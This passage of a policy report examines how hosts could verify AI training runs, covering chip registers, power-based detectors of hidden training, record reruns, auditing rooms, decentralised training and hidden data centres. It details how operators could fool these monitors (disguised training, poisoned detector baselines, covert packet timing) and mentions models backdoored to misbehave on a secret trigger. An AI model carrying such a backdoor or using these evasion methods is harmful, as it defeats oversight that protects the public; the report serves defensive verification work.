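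The strongest versions of such hardware would require new designs, so a host could not add them to a data centre it already has. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system for existing chips. Devices on the network cables would record fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a group of AI servers, and inspectors would later check random samples. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, designed the system for use by rival powers such as the United States and China. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya invites engineers to find its faults.

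### Five checks at a declared site

| Check | Input | Method | Output | Access needed | Readiness | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | Register and delivery records | Compare random racks with the register | Number and type of chips | Server halls | Usable now | Unlisted or relabelled chips |
| Account for their time | Usage logs and power readings | Compare recorded use with capacity | Unexplained computing time | Logs and power supply | Logs usable now; power limits measured on single chips | Energy per operation varies |
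| Tell training from other work | Power or other chip readings | Compare with known patterns | An alarm | Sensors in or near the chips, or a site meter | Tested on up to eight chips; simulated for a site | Disguises and false alarms |
| Match runs to records | Saved weights, data and code | Rerun random parts | Match or mismatch | Confidential records | Exact for inference in tests; approximate for training | Missing records and rounding |
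| Test the model | Weights from the recorded run | Run capability tests | Test scores | Confidential weights | Developers already run tests; sealed testing is a design | Tests that miss an ability |

### Counting the chips

Inspectors can discover missing chips by picking serial numbers from the operator's register and looking for those chips in the building. To find chips that aren't in the register, they have to pick racks at random and check the contents against it.

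The host can also compare the register with import records, the chip exporter's figures and the electricity supply. An extra 5,000 chips would add about five megawatts of demand while running. An operator that generates its own power could hide the extra demand more easily.

Someone could also swap the labels on the chips. To check for this, an inspector could have each chip sign a message with a built-in key, as location checks do. Cankaya would not rely on this between rival states, because a country should distrust any chip it did not make itself, even after inspection. Hardly any host makes advanced AI chips, but a host inspecting an American company's Nvidia chips can probably be less suspicious, since Nvidia has little to gain from forging a customer's serial numbers.

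### Accounting for computing time

An inspector can account for computing time somewhat like nuclear material, by comparing the chip-hours available with those recorded in the operator's logs. In a 30-day month, 35,000 chips provide 25.2 million chip-hours. If the logs cover only 24 million, including idle time and repairs, 1.2 million are unaccounted for. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, the rate assumed earlier for the 35,000-chip site, those chip-hours could have supplied 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-4.

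An operator hiding a run would probably not leave such an obvious gap. It could record the time as idle or as a customer's inference, so the inspector also needs measurements that do not come from the operator's software.

Power is an obvious choice, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work even a perfect power meter could miss. The energy cost of an operation varies. On an Nvidia A100 chip, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers involved. A cheating operator could do its declared work with cheap numbers, let the inspector allow for expensive ones, and spend the difference on hidden work. The energy available limits hidden operations to

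((2.19 − 1.10) × declared operations + uncertainty in idle energy) / 0.51,

with energy in picojoules. The 0.51 is a low estimate for the cheapest hidden operation they measured. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. The variation in energy cost could then conceal hidden work equal to 90% of capacity, and the uncertainty about idle power another 26%. The total is 1.16 times everything the chip could have done in that period using 16-bit numbers. It can exceed one because the hidden work could use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast.

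In the worst case, hidden work could use 1.16 times the chip's capacity, or 0.66 if it were limited to the 16-bit numbers normally used in training. An attack that the researchers ran hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity. Inspectors could reduce the worst case from 1.16 to 0.34 by rerunning the declared work and measuring its energy use, but only if they also knew the chip's clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues say no method of establishing that speed independently is ready for use. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power, the limit falls to 0.059.

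Even 0.059, if it applied to 35,000 newer chips, would let the operator hide about 1.3 × 10^25 operations a month, more than the EU's threshold for an entire model. This estimate is rough because the measurements come from individual A100s, with no limit given for a whole facility. Still, it suggests that inspectors should use power readings to check the operator's logs rather than replace them.

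Inspectors could also make it harder to run hidden work by filling the chips' spare memory with random data. They would then ask for randomly chosen pieces, which the operator could return quickly only if it had kept the data there. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. Engineers have only begun to test this method, which would interrupt normal work.

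### Telling training from other work

Only training updates a model's weights, and each update briefly lowers a chip's power use. In a large run, thousands of chips also alternate between computing and exchanging results, which makes the whole site's power use rise and fall about once a second.

The cheapest method uses sensors already in the chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded power, temperature, memory use and other readings during 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at telling whether a chip was training. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when training was disguised in the hardest ways to detect, which it had not encountered before.

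The classifier also mistook other work for training 3.06% of the time. If all 35,000 chips at a site were answering users' questions, classifying each chip once would produce about 1,070 false alarms. The readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could invent them or replay old ones.

An inspector could use their own sensor to identify what a chip is running. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on AI models it had not seen. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The most effective disguise mixed brief updates to a small part of the model into a stream of inference. The classifier caught it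 48–88% of the time, and adding a rule that looked for a dip in power raised this to at least 98%.

Inspectors don't have to predict every way that undeclared training might be disguised. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on the declared work, so that it would raise an alarm at anything else. In a test on one chip running a very small model, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But at the same rate per chip, 35,000 chips would produce about 4,000 false alarms an hour.

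The detector also depends on its alarm level being set from honest recordings of the declared work. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of these recordings made the detector miss the best-hidden run completely, with no warning that it had failed. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the detector with disguised training of their own.

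A single meter for the whole site would be easier to manage than thousands of probes. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether such a meter could reveal training, using simulated power data. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods, or about three a day. The best disguise, which greatly varied the work in each training step, hid a run in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs over a full day. In small experiments, training with this disguise took 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute.

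These results are promising, but they come from a simulation, not a field trial. The main job in the simulation accounted for nine-tenths of the AI power, so a small training run beside a busy inference service would be harder to detect. Other work with a regular cycle could also cause false alarms.

These detectors are most useful where the host has allowed only inference. If a developer has declared a training run, the inspector expects training and needs to know whether the training under way is the declared run.

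### Rerunning random parts of a training run

This check requires the developer to commit to its records during the run. At regular intervals, it saves the weights, along with the data, code and settings it used since the last save. It gives the inspector a hash of each record, a short string of digits computed from the file. Finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible, so the developer cannot change a record later without the inspector noticing.

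The inspector then chooses intervals at random. The developer produces the files, and a computer repeats the training from one set of saved weights to see whether it arrives at the next. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1% of the developer's records are false, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − (1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.951). The chance is about the same whether the developer has ten thousand records or ten million. But if only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspector would need to check about 3,000 records to raise it to 95%.

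The formula assumes that the records are complete. If the developer leaves a secret run out of them, all 300 checks will pass, so the inspector also needs to count the chips and account for their time. The formula also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If a check exposes a false record only half the time, the chance of detection with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%.

Checking 300 out of 10,000 intervals means repeating 3% of the run. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, 1,000 chips at 10^15 operations a second each would need 35 days to do this. If the developer divided the run into 100,000 shorter intervals, the same number of checks would take three and a half days. But the developer would have to keep 100,000 copies of the weights, which at one terabyte each would take up 100,000 terabytes, not counting the training data and the other information needed to resume the run.

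A rerun can also give a slightly different answer even when the developer is honest. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because the rounding removes each 4, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the chip model, the software and how many requests the chip handles at once. If 1% of honest records failed to match for this reason, an honest developer would have at least one mismatch in 95% of inspections with 300 checks.

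Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that inspectors can largely avoid this problem for inference. A rerun can match the original down to the last bit, provided the operator has recorded the weights, chip model, software, division of work between chips and number of requests processed together. Cankaya also reproduced results from several Nvidia chip models using software on an ordinary processor. The exceptions were some programs for compressed models, because they add numbers in whatever order the numbers arrive.

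Training is harder to reproduce. *OVIG* (2026), a method for auditing training, accepts small differences in the gradients (the calculated directions for adjusting the weights) because exact replay is difficult to deploy in optimised training systems. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar check for fine-tuning, in which the hashes must match exactly but the recomputed numbers only have to fall within a set margin. A margin protects honest developers from false accusations, but it also lets a cheater make small changes undetected. The inspector would need to know how much such changes could alter a model over a long run.

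### Testing the model

A successful rerun shows that the developer trained the model it declared, but the model may still be dangerous, so inspectors also have to test it. They can compare hashes to make sure they are testing the weights from the recorded run and not a weaker model the developer has substituted.

An inspector can also learn things from the training records that tests cannot show. Shavit suggests checking whether the training text included code for attacking computers, or what share of the training steps used reinforcement learning. For instance, a rule could limit test scores only for models that had more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning in writing code. This would partly meet Kaplan's objection to limits based on pretraining loss, because the inspector would know how much training came afterwards.

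A low test score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out. A developer could also have trained the model to behave badly only in response to a secret trigger, and Cankaya lists detecting such backdoors as an open problem. Baker and colleagues add that even a reliable score does not establish that the host chose the right test or the right limit.

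### Protecting the developer's secrets

Developers would be reluctant to show their weights, data and code to a foreign inspector. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a gateway on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The gateway hashes the contents of all the traffic and sends the inspector only the hashes. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the developer can check that it contains only hashes.

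The gateway also changes the timing of data packets and some details in their headers, which an operator could otherwise use to send hidden messages. The gateway is meant to stop the operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work, but it would also help a host that requires consent before weights leave the country. The team estimates that a small group of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

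When an inspector asks for the data behind a hash, the data stays inside the data centre. In Cankaya's plan, it goes to an isolated auditing room with three small groups of computers, one trusted by the developer, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each group reruns the work. If their results agree, only a short result leaves the room, such as confirmation that the record passed. The heavy computing can run on ordinary AI chips that nobody fully trusts. These chips never receive the developer's claimed answer, so they cannot copy it.

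Arms control researchers have faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads. They built "information barriers" that analyse a warhead's radiation and show inspectors only a yes or no. According to Cankaya, three decades of this work failed to produce electronics that both sides trusted, beyond extremely simple chips, so the plan uses separate computers that check one another.

Small leaks would still be possible. A computer could be rigged to produce a fault, which would convey one bit of information, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. Training would also be harder to monitor with network taps. A group of a few hundred chips can serve users with fairly little data crossing its boundary, but the chips in a training run exchange enormous amounts. Inspectors would have to treat the whole training cluster as one group or sample the traffic on its very fast internal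 links.

Cryptography may eventually remove the need for the auditing room. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private data it used. One system took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. This is slow, but Cankaya considers it potentially fast enough for random checks of inference.

### Whether a small host could do this alone

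Cankaya's plan assumes two hostile governments with the best hackers in the world. A small host dealing with one foreign company has an easier task, because the site is under its own law. But protecting secrets could be just as hard, because the developer and the US government may both suspect that the host wants the weights for itself.

A small office of auditors, electrical engineers and computer specialists could check the register, the chips and the usage logs. It could also interview employees and run a confidential line for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively simple, but whether the methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the company. A foreign engineer on a short posting may have little reason to confide in the host's regulator.

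Rerunning parts of large training runs would require much more. The host would need about 1,000 leading chips for days at a time, staff who understand the developer's software, and continuous security for the auditing room. The plan allows for untrusted chips, so the host could borrow them from the operator, but then the company under inspection would control when the inspectors could work.

Hosts with only one or two large sites would do better to share an inspectorate, as EU countries share Euratom's nuclear accounting. A shared inspectorate could own a single computing cluster and keep its specialists busy all year. Developers might prefer this because fewer people would handle their secrets. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the monitoring equipment only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

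A host that cannot yet rerun any training could still require developers to save and hash their training records now. Inspectors could then check those records once they have better software. A developer tempted to falsify the records would have to guess what inspectors might be able to detect years later.

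## Why training runs are harder to verify than uranium

Even if inspectors learn to check declared training runs thoroughly, a host country would face verification problems that uranium exporters don't. Some come from the nature of model weights, and others from how widely developers can spread their work. Uranium inspectors start with a material they can weigh, although ordinary safeguards are weak at finding hidden centrifuge plants.

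### Copies leave no deficit

Because uranium is conserved, removing 25 kg from a plant should leave its accounts about 25 kg short. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so an inspector has no shortfall to find.

The best available substitute for uranium accounting is to account for the chips' time, because an hour of computing spent on one job can't be spent on another. This can help inspectors detect a secret training run, but not track what happens to the weights afterwards. Copying the weights takes almost no computing time, so the accounts would balance however many copies the developer made.

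A host could also monitor the cables leaving the building. But Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that ordinary training puts many copies of a model on different chips, and that developers save more copies throughout the run. A developer that wanted to take a copy out secretly would find this much easier than an outside thief would. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so a developer that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it.

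A stolen copy is also easy to use. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. To contain a dangerous model after training, governments would have to monitor even small clusters. Preventing the training run is far easier, so a host's oversight of training is more valuable but has little room for mistakes.

### FLOP is a loose measure of danger

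An inspector who finds uranium enriched to 4.5% knows that nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it further, but finding that a training run used 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP is not enough to establish whether the model is dangerous.

The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Meanwhile, better methods have reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this reduction by looking for newer models that match older ones with less training compute. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

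Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to produce today. That is 33 days' work for the 35,000-chip site used as an example earlier. The two ends of Barnett's range would have very different effects:

| Years from now | FLOP needed, falling 3-fold a year | Time at the site | FLOP needed, falling 60-fold a year | Time at the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 33 days | 10^26 | 33 days |
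| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 11 days | 1.7 × 10^24 | 13 hours |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 days | 2.8 × 10^22 | 13 minutes |

The 60-fold rate is the top of the range, and it may not last for two years. But even at the slowest rate, the compute needed to train a model with the ability would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little over two years.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some reason to worry less about small clusters. An earlier study had estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient over a decade, or about 2.7 times a year. The newer paper finds that the gain depends heavily on the size of the run. At 10^16 FLOP it might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over the same period, so people with little computing power may have benefited much less from better methods than the earlier estimate suggests. However, a hundred H100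 chips would finish a run of that size in a quarter of a second, so the result may not apply to a cluster that a regulator would care about.

The same research found that progress came in jumps. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of the measured gain came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A host's threshold could work well for years and then fail soon after someone published another advance that large.

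A run's FLOP total also leaves out improvements made after training. Developers can get better results from a finished model by letting it do more computation on each question, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls inference-time scaling.

Supporters of thresholds can reply that FLOP only has to identify the runs that deserve a closer look, and that capability tests can then assess them. This is a good defence as long as the threshold stays below the size of the first dangerous run, but nobody knows what that size is. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them would ban training above a set limit, and the limits ranged from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. People with similar aims therefore disagree by a factor of a thousand, while the IAEA and the US Department of Energy differ by a factor of two over how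 much plutonium to treat as significant.

### The same chips do harmless and dangerous work

Reprocessing needs a special plant, so Australia can require consent for an activity that inspectors can recognise. A data centre can train a dangerous model on the same equipment it uses for other models. Enrichment is a closer comparison, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is, while they can learn a model's abilities only by testing it, and the tests may miss some of them.

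As a remedy, Scher and Thiergart suggest making some clusters physically bad at training by limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but very slow ones to the rest of the site. The slow connections could carry answers to users, but not enough data for the chips to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but would not have to see the developer's code.

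This would suit a host that had approved a site only for inference. It would not help where the developer had permission to train, because training needs the fast connections. It would also work only as long as training requires much more communication than inference, and researchers are working hard to reduce that requirement.

If inspectors cannot resolve their doubts, the operator can cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable because an operator can shut down a whole facility from one point and inspectors can confirm that it stays off. A shutdown would also stop all the harmless work on the site.

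### Runs that cross borders

A host can inspect only the part of a training run that takes place on its territory. Developers already divide their largest runs between buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building, then used more than 100,000 chips across several buildings for Llama 4. Only 11.3% of the network traffic passed between buildings. Meta wants to train future models on millions of chips. No single location can supply enough power for that, so Meta expects to connect regions that may be more than 200 km apart.

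Training runs can also be split over longer distances. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights on 3,072 chips, first in one data centre and then across two about 1,000 km apart, which is farther than Abu Dhabi is from Riyadh. The split run kept more than 96% of the original speed. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, although Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

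When a large company divides a run in this way, governments can still find the sites and know who owns them. Each host has only part of the record, but the hosts could overcome this by sharing reports. They would have much more trouble with the other type of distributed training that *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes, in which a community trains a model together over the internet. Such a run may have no central operator for a host to license. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the "no off-switch problem".

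Covenant-72B was the largest run of this kind when it was reported in March 2026. Anyone with suitable hardware, normally at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, could join or leave at any time (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Each participant trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps, then shared a summary of the changes, compressed more than 146-fold. The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in the usual way on nearly twice as much text.

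Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (fragment of text). With 72 billion weights and 1.1 trillion tokens, the run therefore used about

6 × 72 × 10^9 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is about a thousandth of Grok 4's total and a twentieth of the EU threshold.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts it will catch up this decade, mainly because organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. Spreading the work also wastes compute. Using eight participants instead of one has about the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, and a network of 10,000 might need six times as much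 compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

A training run conducted over the internet can escape a host's rules without matching the largest models. If such runs grew 20-fold again in the year after Covenant-72B, they would reach around 10^25 FLOP. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, so a network of that size is conceivable. Epoch AI concludes that internet training limits which models governments can control by regulating large data centres.

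*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that leading training runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade. Epoch AI's figures suggest this is too pessimistic for the very largest runs, which will probably still need big sites. The warning is more convincing for runs near today's legal thresholds.

### Counting chips and finding hidden sites

Chips are easier to control than uranium in some ways. Many countries can mine uranium, but very few companies can make leading AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies make the high-speed memory, and TSMC makes almost all the processors. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading chips is infeasible today, so governments could track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

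They are less confident about chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. Epoch AI's public catalogue of data centres, which deliberately covers only the largest sites, accounts for 15% of the chips.

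A large site is easy to notice because it needs so much power and cooling. The table shows what an outsider might see at each site, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's description, and how long a run would take there. It assumes that each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible from outside | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
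|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling plant for the building | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like a hospital's or hotel's | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 7.9 years | 79 years |

Most of the evidence that satellite images can reveal data centres comes from one classifier, built by Joshua Clymer. It identified every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single open study cannot establish the smallest detectable site, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the study did not test deliberately hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult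 to hide.

A host can search its own territory more easily than a foreign government can, because it can order electricity companies to hand over their records, fly over any site and send officials to visit. Records of heavy, constant power use would give officials a list of buildings to check, though some might be cryptocurrency mines or factories with the same pattern of use rather than buildings containing AI chips. There are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, so most countries would have a short list.

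Nuclear inspectors can also look for a hidden enrichment plant by checking for missing uranium, since the plant's supply may be absent from somebody's accounts. A hidden data centre needs chips, so a chip register could provide a similar clue. This is partly why Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret buildings. The register would work best for chips sold after it began, and the millions of chips with uncertain owners would remain a gap for years.

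### No inspectorate to rely on

Australia can rely on the IAEA to visit its customers' plants, but a host country would have to hire and train its own inspectors before it could check compliance with its terms. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals, seven of which include on-site inspectors, but they leave open who would employ the inspectors, who would settle disputes and what would follow a violation.

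The IAEA gained some of its present powers only in 1997, with the Additional Protocol. Data centre inspectors could likewise start by counting chips and add more technical checks later. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START arms control treaties despite deep distrust of each other. A new inspectorate is therefore possible, but governments would need a strong reason to create one.

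In the meantime, a host could make refusal to cooperate a breach in itself. A regulator could then suspend an operator's licence for turning inspectors away, without first proving what was happening inside the facility. Baker and colleagues note that governments can treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation.

A national inspectorate would still have a credibility problem. In the Emirates, G42 is paying for the Abu Dhabi campus and the government badly wants it to succeed, so other countries might not accept an Emirati inspector's assurance that a run there was safe. The IAEA is valuable to Australia partly because it doesn't profit from the plants it inspects.

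### Recalling a model

Nuclear exporters cannot always recover what they supplied, as Canada found with the reactor it gave India. But a country that keeps uranium against its supplier's wishes has a limited amount, and other countries don't get any of it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people may download them, and each can make more copies.

Governments can force a developer to withdraw a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, as the US Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June 2026. Barnett thinks officials might also be able to limit the damage if a developer had shared the weights with only a small group, but they could not confirm that nobody had passed them on. No later penalty could reverse the publication of weights, so a host would have a strong reason to require consent beforehand.

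### How much warning a host would get

One test in American nuclear law is whether the government would learn of a diversion early enough to respond. The host of a training run needs to know about the danger before the developer finishes the model and sends it abroad. A one-terabyte weights file would take about 13 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed for a data centre connection. By contrast, a state that had diverted plutonium metal would still need seven to ten days to make bomb components.

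During the run, though, a host with good equipment might have more time than nuclear inspectors often get. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 33 days at the 35,000-chip site. If a power meter revealed undeclared training within a day, as the best methods usually did in simulations, the regulator would have 32 days to stop it. If the regulator had only monthly usage reports and another 30 days to question any gaps, it could easily find out after the run was over. At a site with 100,000 chips, the run would take only 12 days.

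Those figures assume that the model becomes dangerous at the end of the run. It might become dangerous earlier, and the developer could already be using a partly trained version. Barnett argues that nobody can currently predict a system's abilities before training it, or recognise a point of no return in advance. Capability tests during the run would help, but a host that waited for a clear sign of danger might see it too late or never.

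The most dependable warning of a large training run comes before training starts. A large data centre takes about two years to connect to the grid, and its chips arrive in shipments that customs officers can count. The host can tell from these signs how large a run the site could support and how quickly, but not which model the developer will train. This gives the host time to write consent terms and install its meters while the developer still needs permits.

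A host would get no such notice of hidden sites, but the hardest ones to find are also slow. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 289 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so a host that checked electricity records every three months would have at least two chances to notice it. If better methods cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, the same site could produce an equally capable model in 96 days a year from now and in 32 days the year after, when quarterly checks could miss the entire run.
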